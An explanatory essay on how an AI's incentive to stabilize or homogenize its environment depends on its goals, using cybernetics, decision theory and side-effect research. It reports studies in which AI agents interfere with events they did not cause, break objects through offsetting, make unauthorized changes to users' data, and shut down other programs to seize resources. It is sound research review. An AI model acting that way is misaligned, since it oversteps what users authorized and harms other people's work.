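# How the incentive to reduce environmental variety depends on an AI's goal structure

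## What it means to reduce the world's variety

An agent is any system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. When those surroundings keep changing in ways it did not choose, the agent can adapt by learning what tends to happen and keeping a suitable response ready for each case. It can also change the surroundings so that fewer things happen that call for a response. Farmers do the first when they read forecasts and the second when they drain marshes. A very capable AI system could do both on a far larger scale, and its choice between them would matter a good deal to everyone else living in the same surroundings.

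One view is that a simpler world helps with almost any goal, so almost any AI would tend to reduce the world's variety. A rival view is that this tendency comes from particular goals, especially those that require a fixed outcome, and is weak or absent for others. Choosing between these views requires precise definitions, because "reducing the world's variety" can mean several different things.

### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

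The basic arithmetic comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents it as a game between two players. The first player picks a disturbance, a change in the environment that the agent did not choose and that can affect what it cares about. The second player, the regulator, sees the disturbance and picks a response. A table known to both gives the outcome for every pairing. Some outcomes are acceptable, such as a water bath staying between 36 and 37 °C, and the regulator succeeds if it can reach one of them whatever the first player does.

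Suppose an AI system runs a greenhouse that sits at 20 °C in mild weather. Four kinds of weather occur, and the system can control only a heater, which it can leave off or switch on to add five degrees. The table shows the temperature inside.

| Weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Hard frost | 10 | 15 |
| Cold | 15 | 20 |
| Mild | 20 | 25 |
| Hot | 25 | 30 |

If only 20 °C is acceptable, the system succeeds in cold weather (heater on) and mild weather (heater off) but fails in the other two kinds of weather, however it uses the heater.

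Ashby's general result concerns variety, the number of distinct states a system can be in. It is often convenient to measure variety in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of that number, so four kinds of weather have a variety of 2 bits and two heater settings have 1 bit. The count depends partly on the observer. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close up can distinguish 64 states, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36.

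In these terms the law of requisite variety is a floor under the outcomes:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses (all in bits).

The proof assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances always produce different outcomes when the response is fixed. To get the same outcome in two different rows, the regulator must therefore switch columns. With two columns, at most two rows can share an outcome, so four rows need at least two outcomes. The greenhouse can reach this minimum by heating in frost and mild weather and leaving the heater off in cold and hot weather, so that the temperature is always either 15 or 25. Neither temperature is the target. The law limits how few outcomes a regulator can achieve, regardless of whether those outcomes are good.

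The assumption about columns often fails, because many systems absorb some variety by themselves, as a thick wall buffers a room against changes in temperature outside. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for this buffering. It subtracts both the buffering and the variety of responses from the variety of disturbances to get the minimum variety of outcomes. The same entry rejects the popular, stronger claim that a regulator always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium, for example, survives in a complicated environment with roughly two responses, speeding up or slowing down its random movement.

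In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) called the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to build a controller. The warning is the more useful criticism, since calling it a tautology takes away little that Ashby had claimed. His book describes the law as a fact about rectangular tables that "owes nothing to experiment".

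### Three remedies

A regulator that falls short can close the gap from three sides.

The greenhouse system can acquire more responses. If it gains a stronger heater setting that adds ten degrees and a cooler that takes away five, it has four responses to four kinds of weather and can hold 20 °C throughout. It can also face fewer disturbances. If frost and hot spells stopped reaching the greenhouse, the existing heater would be enough. Alternatively, whoever sets the standard can widen the set of acceptable temperatures. If the crop grows well enough anywhere from 15 to 25 °C, the system already succeeds.

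The second remedy is milder in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* than it sounds. A regulator of fixed capacity can only hope to discover that the disturbances are less varied than they seemed. For example, two components that looked independent may turn out to move together, so there are fewer cases than first estimated. The regulator has found a pattern without changing the world. Ashby's regulator takes the table and the disturbances as given, but an agent powerful enough to alter its surroundings can also reduce the actual number of disturbances. The inequality gives no reason to prefer finding a pattern over reducing the disturbances, or either over a better heater, so any preference has to come from the goal and from the resources and effort each option requires.

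### Entropy and surprise

Counting states treats a daily event and a once-in-a-century event alike, so most later work uses probabilities. Suppose the weather is mild on half of all days, cold on a quarter, frosty on an eighth, and hot on an eighth. The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm (again to base 2) of the probability that the agent's model assigned to it. For an agent that knows these frequencies, a mild day carries 1 bit of surprise, a cold day 2 bits, and a frosty or hot day 3 bits.

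Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Here it is 1.75 bits, a little under the 2 bits of variety. The two would be equal only if all four kinds of weather were equally likely. Entropy is also the average surprise of an agent whose model is accurate. An agent that wrongly thought all four equally likely would have 2 bits of surprise every day, and learning the true frequencies would lower its average to 1.75 bits. To lower it further, the agent would need new information, such as a forecast, or the weather itself would have to become more predictable.

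### Four things that are easy to confuse

Learning about the world reduces the agent's uncertainty but doesn't change the world. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) makes this precise in terms of entropy. A measurement lowers a system's entropy only for observers who know the result. Lowering it for all observers requires acting directly on the system.

They also proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit of entropy more than it could have removed without any information. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller cannot reduce the entropy. Looking gives it one bit of information, so it can then make sure the switch is up, which removes the one bit of entropy. But a controller that could force the switch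 up from either position would not need to look. Force can therefore substitute for knowledge, and an agent may be able to control something it understands poorly.

The heater cancels disturbances as they arrive. Ashby contrasts two ways of doing this, using the examples of a tortoise's shell, which blocks blows passively, and a fencer without armour, who watches the opponent and parries. When the fencer succeeds, blood volume and the other variables that matter for survival stay normal, but the duel is as dangerous as ever and the fencer's arm has to move a great deal. A good regulator keeps variety away from the few variables it protects, and it may have to create variety elsewhere to do so. A searchlight, for example, swings through a wide range of angles to hold its angle to an aircraft at zero. Describing control as the destruction of variety can obscure this. Ashby used the same reasoning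 to explain why higher animals seek out novelty through play and curiosity, which give them information about the world that they can use to respond better.

Removing the sources of disturbance is different in kind because it affects other parties. If the greenhouse system put a glass roof over its whole valley, it would also keep frost and hot spells from the neighbours, who may have wanted the frost to kill pests or the open sky for some other reason. What counts as a disturbance depends on the goal. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a wire that carries both a conversation and the irregular signal of an electrical component. Someone listening to the conversation would treat the signal as noise, while an engineer measuring the component would treat the conversation as noise. An agent that removes whatever disturbs it may therefore remove something others value, and some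 of what disturbs it may be people going about their business.

The line between cancelling variety and removing it is not always sharp. Like a tortoise's shell, the roof shelters what is under it but leaves the weather above unchanged. In practice, the distinction depends on how much of the world the roof covers.

Homogenization, in the strict sense, means making things alike. The greenhouse system might replace forty crops with one, so that a single temperature suits every bed. The system would then have fewer crops to look after, but the weather would not change.

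### Predictable is not the same as uniform

A botanical garden with a thousand species, each in its own bed and labelled on a map, is diverse but can still be predictable. Identifying the species in a randomly chosen bed takes about 10 bits of information, but a gardener who has the map and the bed number can predict exactly which species is there. A pure gas in a sealed flask contains only one kind of molecule, yet nobody can predict where a given molecule will be a second from now, even though the pressure on the glass is very steady. Whether the garden or the gas is more predictable depends on which variable is being predicted.

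Constraint makes prediction possible. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* defines a constraint as a relation that occurs when there is less variety under one condition than under another. An anti-aircraft gunner could not predict the position of an aircraft that could jump from any point in the sky to any other. The gunner's predictions are useful only to the extent that real aircraft cannot do this. Similarly, three traffic lamps could show eight combinations, but British signals show only four, in a fixed order. Such constraints make the state of each part of a system depend on other parts or on its own past, without requiring the parts to be alike.

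Homogenization can make an agent's results less steady. Suppose a hundred beds each have a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year. If they hold a hundred unrelated crops, the failures are independent, and the number of failed beds averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3. If they all hold one crop that is vulnerable to one blight, the beds fail together or not at all, and the average is still 10 but the standard deviation is 30. Yet the single crop lowers entropy. The full record of which beds failed carries about 47 bits of uncertainty with unrelated crops and less than half a bit with the single crop. Entropy depends on how many possibilities there are and how evenly probability is spread over them, not on how much each one matters. An agent that needs a dependable harvest therefore has a reason to keep the beds different, while an agent that only wanted to guess the record correctly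 would do better with the single crop.

### Where goals come in

Decision theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, to represent how much it matters. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a day at 20 °C in the greenhouse has a utility of 10, and a day at 15 or 25 °C has a utility of 6. One plan is to keep the greenhouse at 20 °C whenever possible, and otherwise as close to it as possible. With the weather frequencies given above, this plan yields 10 on three days out of four and 6 on the rest, so its expected utility is 9 a day. The plan that reaches Ashby's floor produces only two temperatures and yields 6 every day. The first plan is better even though it has three outcomes rather than two, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no general reason to minimize variety, even in the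 variable it regulates.

The agent may still have a reason to reduce variety in the weather. Without frost and hot spells, the same system would earn 10 every day, so the valley roof is worth up to one unit a day to it. The roof would then be an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps achieve a further goal. An instrumental goal is convergent if it helps with most goals. But the stronger heater and the cooler would also raise daily earnings to 10, and if they cost less than the roof, the agent has no reason to change the valley's weather. Its incentive to reduce the world's variety therefore depends on how much it would cost to adapt instead.

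It also depends on how utility varies with outcomes, which differs sharply across four kinds of goal. A stability-seeking goal is to hold some variable at a target, preserve a state or experience little surprise, such as keeping the greenhouse at 20 °C. For an open-ended maximizer, such as a system built to grow as many tomatoes as possible, more of some quantity is always better. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected result reaches a set level, so it would take the first plan with an expected yield of ten tonnes. A bounded goal, such as filling an order for ten tonnes by October, stops gaining value at a cap, a threshold or a deadline, but an agent pursuing it still maximizes expected utility and so benefits from anything that makes the ten tonnes more certain.

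## Measuring how much a goal gains from a steadier world

The valley roof would have raised the greenhouse system's average utility from 9 to 10, so it was worth up to one unit a day to the system. The same subtraction works for any goal, so it can serve as a common measure.

Let d be a disturbance expressed as a number, and let V(d) be the best utility the agent can reach when the disturbance is d. The agent sees d, chooses its best response and ends up with V(d). The gain from stabilizing is the expected utility the agent gains when d stops varying and stays at its average:

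gain from stabilizing = V(average d) − average of V(d).

The comparison fixes d at its average so that it measures only the gain from steadiness. If the weather became both sunnier and steadier, a grower might welcome the change merely because it was sunnier.

Whether the gain is positive depends on how V bends. Write m for the average of d. Close to m, V(d) is approximately V(m) + V′(m)(d − m) + ½V″(m)(d − m)², where V′ is the slope of V and V″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Deviations above and below m cancel on average, so the middle term disappears, and the average of (d − m)² is the variance of d. This leaves

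gain from stabilizing ≈ −½ × V″(m) × variance of d.

The approximation is exact when V is quadratic. It can be badly wrong when V has a kink or a jump, for example when an agent cares only whether output passes a threshold. Such cases require the exact subtraction.

### The running example

Suppose the greenhouse gets either 8 or 12 hours of sunlight a day, with equal probability, and the system sees which before it acts. The system can also spend some of its resources on mirrors and shades above the valley to fix the sunlight at 10 hours every day. The average of d is 10 and its variance is 4, so the gain from stabilizing is roughly −2V″. The table shows three possible shapes for V.

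| Shape of V | V(8) | V(10) | V(12) | Average when d varies | Gain from stabilizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave: 30d − d² − 100 | 76 | 100 | 116 | 96 | 4 |
| Linear: 10d | 80 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 0 |
| Convex: d² | 64 | 100 | 144 | 104 | −4 |

A concave V flattens as d rises. This agent loses 24 units if d drops from 10 hours to 8 but gains only 16 if d rises from 10 to 12, so variation hurts on balance and the agent would give up as much as 4 units to end it. With a linear V, the loss and the gain are both 20, and the agent is indifferent. A convex V gets steeper as d rises, so the agent gains 44 units from two extra hours and loses only 36 from two fewer. It would give up as much as 4 units to keep the sunlight variable.

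All three agents prefer more sunlight to less, so whether an agent wants a variable to be higher or lower does not show whether it wants the variable to be steadier. If an agent's goal is to hold a variable at a target, V is concave unless the agent can cancel every disturbance. For other goals, the shape of V has to be worked out case by case.

The table gives each agent's gain in that agent's own units of utility. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten would multiply its gain by ten without changing its choices. For agents with different goals, only the signs of these gains are therefore directly comparable. Comparing their sizes requires measuring how much of a shared resource, such as money or energy, each agent would give up to fix d.

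### Where the bend comes from

The curvature of V comes from what the agent values and how well it can respond after seeing d. The agent's values determine how its utility would change with d if its response stayed the same.

Suppose the system chooses an amount of plant feed, x. Feed works better in bright weather, so with d hours of sunlight the crop is worth d × x, and the feed costs ½x². For now, let the system's utility equal the crop's value minus the cost of the feed. If the system had to choose x before seeing the weather, it would do best to choose 10, earning 30 on a dull day and 70 on a bright one. The average is 50, exactly what it would get with 10 hours of sunlight every day, so stabilizing the sunlight gains it nothing. If it sees the weather first, it sets x equal to d and earns ½d², which is 32 on a dull day and 72 on a bright one. The average is now 52, so fixing the sunlight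 at 10 hours would lower its average utility by 2 units a day. Mandler (2017), in *Pure advantage of risk*, gives the same reason why riskier technologies can raise expected output. Producers use a technology intensively when it turns out well and switch to other methods when it turns out badly.

With the same greenhouse and weather, the gain from stabilizing changes with what the system values. If its utility is the square root of its net earnings, V rises linearly with d, and the gain returns to zero. If its utility is the logarithm of net earnings, which flattens faster, the gain becomes positive. The system feeds the plants the same way in all three cases.

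If we ignore the resources used in responding, flexibility can lower an agent's gain from stabilizing its environment but never raise it. An agent that is free to respond does as well on an average day as one that must always use the response that suits the average. It does at least as well on every other day, so variation harms it less or benefits it more.

Economists found these two forces when they studied unstable prices. Newbery and Stiglitz (1982), in *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices*, recall two early results. Waugh showed in 1944 that consumers prefer varying prices to a constant price at their arithmetic mean, and Oi showed in 1961 that competitive firms earn higher profits when prices vary. Buyers can buy more when the price is low, and firms can produce more when it is high. Risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the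 same average, has the opposite effect. *Consumer's Surplus, Price Instability, and Consumer Welfare* (Turnovsky and colleagues, 1980) showed that a consumer's attitude to an unstable price depends on four quantities: how strongly demand responds to price, how strongly it responds to income, the share of the budget spent on the good, and risk aversion. Boyd and Bellemare (2019) explain in *The Microeconomics of Agricultural Price Risk* that stronger responses favour instability and greater risk aversion favours stability, while the effect of the budget share is indeterminate. They report a similar pattern for firms. This literature supports the yardstick, but it doesn't establish in general whether stability is better.

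Steadying one variable can unsettle another. Suppose a grower sells 8 tonnes of tomatoes at a price of 12 in a bad year and 12 tonnes at a price of 8 in a good one, earning 96 either way. If a public store buys and sells tomatoes to hold the price at 9.6, the grower's income varies, from 76.8 in a bad year to 115.2 in a good one. Newbery and Stiglitz found that when such side effects combine with farmers' adjustments to their output, stabilizing prices can leave both producers and consumers worse off. The example also shows a limit of the yardstick. The store could not have fixed the price at its average of 10, because buyers would not have taken the whole of the average harvest at that price. An agent that intervenes in a market, or in any other system that adjusts to its actions, may be unable to remove the variation while keeping the average.

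### Seeing a variable and setting it

Decision analysts distinguish the value of information about a variable from the value of control over it. The value of information is how much better an agent can do by seeing the variable before choosing, and the value of control is how much better it can do by setting the variable. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) describes these as the most one should pay a clairvoyant and a wizard, respectively. In the greenhouse, seeing the sunlight before choosing the feed raises the average from 50 to 52, so the information is worth 2 units a day. Fixing the sunlight at 10 makes the information worthless, and the system loses exactly those 2 units.

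In a standard decision with a single agent who maximizes expected utility, free information never lowers that expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The result holds because an agent that learns something can always act as it would have done anyway. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible decision theories for such agents. The result can also fail when other agents are involved, since a rival who knows the agent is better informed may behave differently.

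Fixing a variable has no such guarantee, because variables often carry information. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook section, describes an agent that must decide whether to report a fire and can first check for smoke. Its expected utility is −22.6. If the agent could instead control whether there was smoke, but could not see whether there was a fire, its expected utility would fall to −23.2, because smoke it had made or suppressed would no longer be a sign of fire. Shachter and Heckerman make a similar point about a shop that orders stock based on a sales forecast. The shop would learn nothing about its customers by forcing the forecast to read "highest demand." A more accurate forecast would be worth paying for, even though it would vary as much as demand itself.

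Control never harms an agent that keeps the information it had and can leave the variable alone. In the feeding example, a system with full control of the sunlight would choose 12 hours every day and earn 72, which is 20 more than before. This would remove the variation as a by-product of seeking the best level, even though the system would have given up 2 units a day to prevent someone from fixing the sunlight at 10 hours. The gain from stabilizing leaves this effect out. A zero or negative gain therefore shows only that the agent has no reason to remove variety for the sake of steadiness. A powerful agent might still remove it while pursuing a better level.

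### What an instrumental control incentive detects

A variable can have positive value of control even if the agent cannot affect it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program had no way to cause it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore define a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, for variables that an agent can influence and that matter to its utility.

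An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its expected utility would change if that variable behaved as though the agent had made some other decision, while everything else followed from the decision it actually made. This must hold for every optimal way of acting. Everitt and colleagues also give a test that requires only a diagram of causes and effects. The incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

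Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its choices influence users' opinions, which influence clicks, so the diagram permits an incentive to shape opinions. They suggest that the system might stir up strong emotions because emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict. That would make the world more predictable, but this result depends on the assumption about emotional users. The definition requires only that expected utility differ, in either direction.

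Suppose each greenhouse agent in the table has a single lever that can hold sunlight at 10 hours, leave it at 8 or 12, or spread it to 6 or 14. The concave agent averages 100, 96 and 84 under these three settings, so it holds the sunlight steady. The convex agent averages 100, 104 and 116, so it spreads the sunlight as widely as the lever allows. Both have an instrumental control incentive on sunlight, and their diagrams are identical. The linear agent has the same diagram, but it averages 100 under every setting, so it has no such incentive.

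An instrumental control incentive therefore shows that influencing a variable is useful to an agent, but not that making the variable steadier would be. It also does not measure how useful the influence is. Everitt and colleagues note that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of incentives, because the diagrams leave out the quantities involved.

### Sign, size and cost

Even a positive gain may be too small to matter. *Macroeconomic Priorities*, a 2003 lecture by Lucas, estimated how much consumption Americans should be willing to give up to remove all year-to-year variation around its trend. Its formula, half the product of risk aversion and the variance, is a version of the approximation above. With a standard deviation of 3.2 per cent and a risk aversion of 1, the result is about 0.05 per cent of consumption. Raising risk aversion to 4, the top of the range Lucas cites,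 increases this to only about 0.2 per cent.

People give far higher figures when asked directly. *What Would You Pay to Eliminate Business Cycles or Inflation?* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that they would sacrifice 5 to 6 per cent of lifetime consumption to eliminate economic ups and downs. Some of the difference may arise because people are thinking of their own jobs, and a recession hits some households much harder than the average. Lucas also notes that a policy that reduced the variation would lower welfare if business cycles were the economy's efficient responses to changes in technology.

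The formula also leaves out several costs. The feed used on a given day is already part of V, but the cost of keeping pumps and sensors ready is not, and neither is the computation needed to predict the weather and choose a response. An agent that fixes d can save on both, but it has to pay for the fixing. It gains overall only if

gain from stabilizing + savings on responding and computing > cost of stabilizing.

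This condition compares stabilizing with responding, but an agent can also ignore the disturbance. Suppose readiness and computing take 3 units a day from the feeding system's yield, while fixing the sunlight takes half a unit. Responding then yields 49 and stabilizing yields 49.5. But using 10 units of feed every day without looking at the sky would yield 50 on average, with nothing subtracted. Saving computation favours a steadier world only when ignoring the variation would also substantially reduce what the agent achieves, and any argument that nearly all goals favour simplicity for this reason must account for that option.

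The cost of stabilizing is easy to underestimate. According to Boyd and Bellemare, early work on price stabilization ignored it, while later work on storage recognized that a buffer stock will eventually run out. An agent may settle for partial stabilization. If the mirrors and shades could only narrow the range to 9 or 11 hours, the concave agent would still gain 3 of the 4 units it would get from full stabilization. But in other problems, as Matheson and Matheson (2005) warn in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, a perfect intervention can be very valuable while a somewhat imperfect one is worth little.

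Greater capability affects both sides of the condition. A more capable AI could fix the sunlight using fewer resources, which makes stabilizing more attractive. But it could also respond better to whatever sunlight arrived, which reduces what it would gain from fixing it.

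## Goals that fix a target or preserve the present state

The incentive to stabilize the environment should be strongest for an agent whose goal is to keep something steady. Suppose the greenhouse crop needs exactly 10 hours of light a day, and the system loses utility equal to the square of the difference, in hours, between the actual light and that target. The weather still brings 8 or 12 hours of sunlight with equal probability. A system that cannot respond misses the target by 2 hours every day and loses 4 units. If the mirrors and shades above the valley fixed the sunlight at 10 hours, the system would lose nothing, so its gain from stabilizing is 4 units a day.

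Now give the system lamps and blinds that correct the light inside the greenhouse. Correcting it by u hours costs c × u², where c measures how expensive corrections are. On a day when the sunlight misses the target by e hours, the total loss is

(e − u)² + c × u².

The best correction is u = e/(1 + c), which leaves a loss of e² × c/(1 + c). Since e² is 4 on both kinds of day, the system loses 4c/(1 + c) a day. It would lose nothing if the sunlight stayed at 10 hours, so it would gain 4c/(1 + c) a day from stabilizing the sunlight.

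| Cost of correcting, c | Share of the error corrected | Gain from stabilizing |
|---|---|---|
| Correction impossible | 0% | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.36 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

A system with a fixed target therefore gains from removing disturbances only to the extent that cancelling them takes effort or is impossible. When c is 0.1, the light inside misses the target by only 11 minutes, and about nine-tenths of the remaining loss comes from the effort of running the lamps and blinds. Making the sunlight constant would save this system effort but barely improve the light on the crop.

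Having too few responses, the shortage that Ashby's law describes, can have the same effect as having expensive ones. If the lamps and blinds cost nothing to run but could shift the light by at most one hour, the system would still miss by an hour every day, and it would gain 1 by stabilizing.

At half a unit a day, the mirrors and shades are worth having only if c is above 1/7. If an advance cut the penalty for corrections tenfold, taking c from 1 to 0.1, the system would lose its reason to use the mirrors and shades, unless the same advance also brought the half unit below 0.36. Larger disturbances strengthen the reason to use them, because the loss grows with the square of the error. If sunlight alternated between 6 and 14 hours, steadying it would be worth four times as much, and the mirrors and shades would be worth having even at c = 0.1.

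### Noise in linear-quadratic control

In this example the system measures the day's sunlight before it corrects the light. Many controllers detect a disturbance only after it has struck, and the error persists until they correct it. Engineers often study such problems with linear-quadratic control, in which the state changes according to a linear equation and the penalty depends on the squares of the errors and corrections.

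Let x be the number of degrees by which the greenhouse misses its target temperature. Each hour the system makes a correction u and incurs a penalty of x² + c × u². The weather then adds a random push w, so the next hour's error is x + u + w. The pushes average zero, have variance W, and are independent of one another and of the system's actions.

Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, solves the general problem by working backwards from the end. In the greenhouse case, suppose that the lowest expected cost from the next hour onwards, starting with an error z, has the form P × z² + q, where P and q are fixed numbers. This is true in the final hour, when there is nothing left to decide and q is zero. One hour earlier, the system chooses u to minimize

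x² + c × u² + the average of P × (x + u + w)² + q.

Multiplying out the squared term gives P(x + u)² + 2P(x + u)w + Pw². The middle part averages zero, because w averages zero whatever the system does. The last part averages P × W. The noise therefore adds P × W to the expected cost, an amount that doesn't depend on u, so the best correction is the one the system would make without noise, u = −P × x/(P + c). Substituting it back gives another cost that is a multiple of x² plus a constant, so the same argument works for every earlier hour.

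The best rule does not depend on the noise, which the notes call strange. Todorov (2014) derives the same result in continuous time. The result depends on the pushes being added to the state. If larger corrections brought larger random errors, the noise would change the rule too.

Over a long run, P settles at the positive number for which P² = P + c, and the system's average hourly loss is P × W. If the weather pushes the temperature up or down by 2 degrees with equal probability, W is 4. The hourly loss is then about 6.5 when c is 1 and 4.4 when c is 0.1. It is still 4 when c is 0, because each push keeps the temperature off target for an hour before the system can correct it. Easy correction can therefore fully replace a steadier world only if the agent can see disturbances coming or cancel them at once.

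A simulation in the Stanford notes, with five state variables, two controls and 30 steps, shows the value of foresight. The best feedback rule had an expected cost of 224.2, compared with 137.6 for a controller that knew every disturbance in advance. A plan fixed at the start on the assumption of no disturbances had a cost of 423.7, only slightly below the 442.0 for doing nothing. Part of each figure comes from the random starting state rather than the disturbances, but the comparison shows that an agent can greatly lower its cost by responding to disturbances and predicting them, before it tries to reduce them.

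In this model the system cannot change W. If it could, it would accept a loss of up to P an hour for each unit of variance it removed. Yet its rule for correcting errors would be the same in a calm valley as in a stormy one. Watching a thermostat correct the temperature is therefore little help in predicting what a more powerful controller with the same goal would do to the weather.

### Preserving the starting state

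Some goals preserve a state of the environment instead of a number. AI researchers encountered them while working on side effects, the unnecessary changes an agent makes while doing its task. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase in its path, and listing every such object in advance is impractical. One remedy is to penalize the agent for changing its surroundings, which requires a baseline to measure the changes against.

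*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies penalties that combine a baseline state with a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times the deviation, where β sets the weight of the penalty. One possible baseline is the starting state, and another is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing.

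Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a gridworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi forward one square after each move, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Stepping into the dish's square knocks the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal just as quickly without doing so.

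With the starting state as the baseline, the agent knocked the dish off and the person went hungry. This happened with two measures of deviation. One of them, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains the dish, so it avoids a penalty by saving the dish. With the do-nothing baseline, the sushi is also eaten in the comparison state, and the agent left the dish alone.

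On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, the starting-state penalty scored 0 with both measures, while the do-nothing baseline scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so in this environment the starting-state penalty was worse than no penalty.

The one exception was unreachability, a cruder penalty that measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state itself. The agent could never restore the exact starting state, so this penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices. The agent left the sushi alone for the same reason that an agent with no penalty usually did.

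In the greenhouse, the incentive to stabilize sunlight depends on the penalty's baseline. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between today's sunlight and the 10 hours recorded on the day the system started. A system with no other means of response then gains 4 from stabilizing, as it does with the fixed target. If the penalty instead compares today's sunlight with what it would have been without the system, the system incurs no penalty on an 8-hour or a 12-hour day, because it caused neither. Holding the sunlight at 10 would now incur a penalty of 4 units a day, so the system has a reason not to interfere.

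A baseline that changes over time can still produce odd behaviour. In a second gridworld, a vase moves along the belt and will break at the end unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50 points. With the do-nothing baseline, several versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off, collect the points and put it back to break. The agent did this because the vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. The starting-state baseline, which had failed with the sushi, worked well here.

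A stepwise baseline produced better results. It compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action, and it avoided both interference and offsetting. But doing nothing can be a poor standard for comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

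These small demonstrations show that a goal of preserving the present can make an agent stop events it did not cause, but not how often a larger system would do so. The researchers designed the environments to expose particular failures, gave the agent a perfect simulation of what inaction would lead to, and presented the results as a proof of concept.

### What followed

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later made the idea of interference more exact. In that paper, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, it could earn more from the side-effect term than it would by following a default course such as doing nothing.

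They applied this test to an agent rewarded for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. This agent has no particular state to preserve, yet it also took the sushi, because tasks involving the dish become impossible once someone eats it. It interfered in every episode when the researchers computed its reward exactly, and an average of 0.64 times per episode when a neural network approximated it. Counting only the tasks that would also have been achievable after doing nothing reduced these figures to 0 and 0.05. The researchers proved that this change removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where nothing happens by chance. They left environments with randomness, which matter most for an agent facing real disturbances, to future work.

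The same study abandoned the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent must open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted gives it a reason to close the door. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that neither baseline was satisfactory, since the stepwise baseline prevents useful offsetting and the never-acted baseline also permits harmful offsetting.

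Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed the main successor to relative reachability in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to more complex environments. But by 2021 Turner had already become less hopeful that limiting impact would make a very capable AI safe. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that such a control would create bad competitive dynamics. Some research still uses the do-nothing comparison, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which uses the stepwise version.

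*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made against what the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. An agent that followed this standard would have no reason to keep its surroundings from changing, because changes made by others don't count against it.

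Current agents do interfere with other activity, but apparently to obtain resources rather than to make their environment steadier. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on computers where another task already held something they needed, such as memory or a meeting room. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. One agent shut down a running program to free a graphics processor. A steadier environment would have helped that agent only if it also freed the processor.

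### One variable, many variables or the whole world

How much of its environment an agent has an incentive to stabilize depends on what it is trying to keep constant. If it protects only the light on one crop, it has no reason to reduce disturbances that never reach the crop, and it can often counter the others near the crop with lamps, blinds or a thicker roof. It can also let variety increase elsewhere, as Ashby's searchlight does.

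Protecting more variables makes it more attractive to remove a shared cause of disturbance, because the system has to correct each variable separately but only has to remove the shared cause once. Suppose c is 0.1 and the sunlight disturbs soil moisture as well as light, with the same losses and effort of correction for each. With one variable, the gain from steadier sunlight was 0.36, too little to justify mirrors and shades that take half a unit a day. With two, the gain is 0.73, which is enough.

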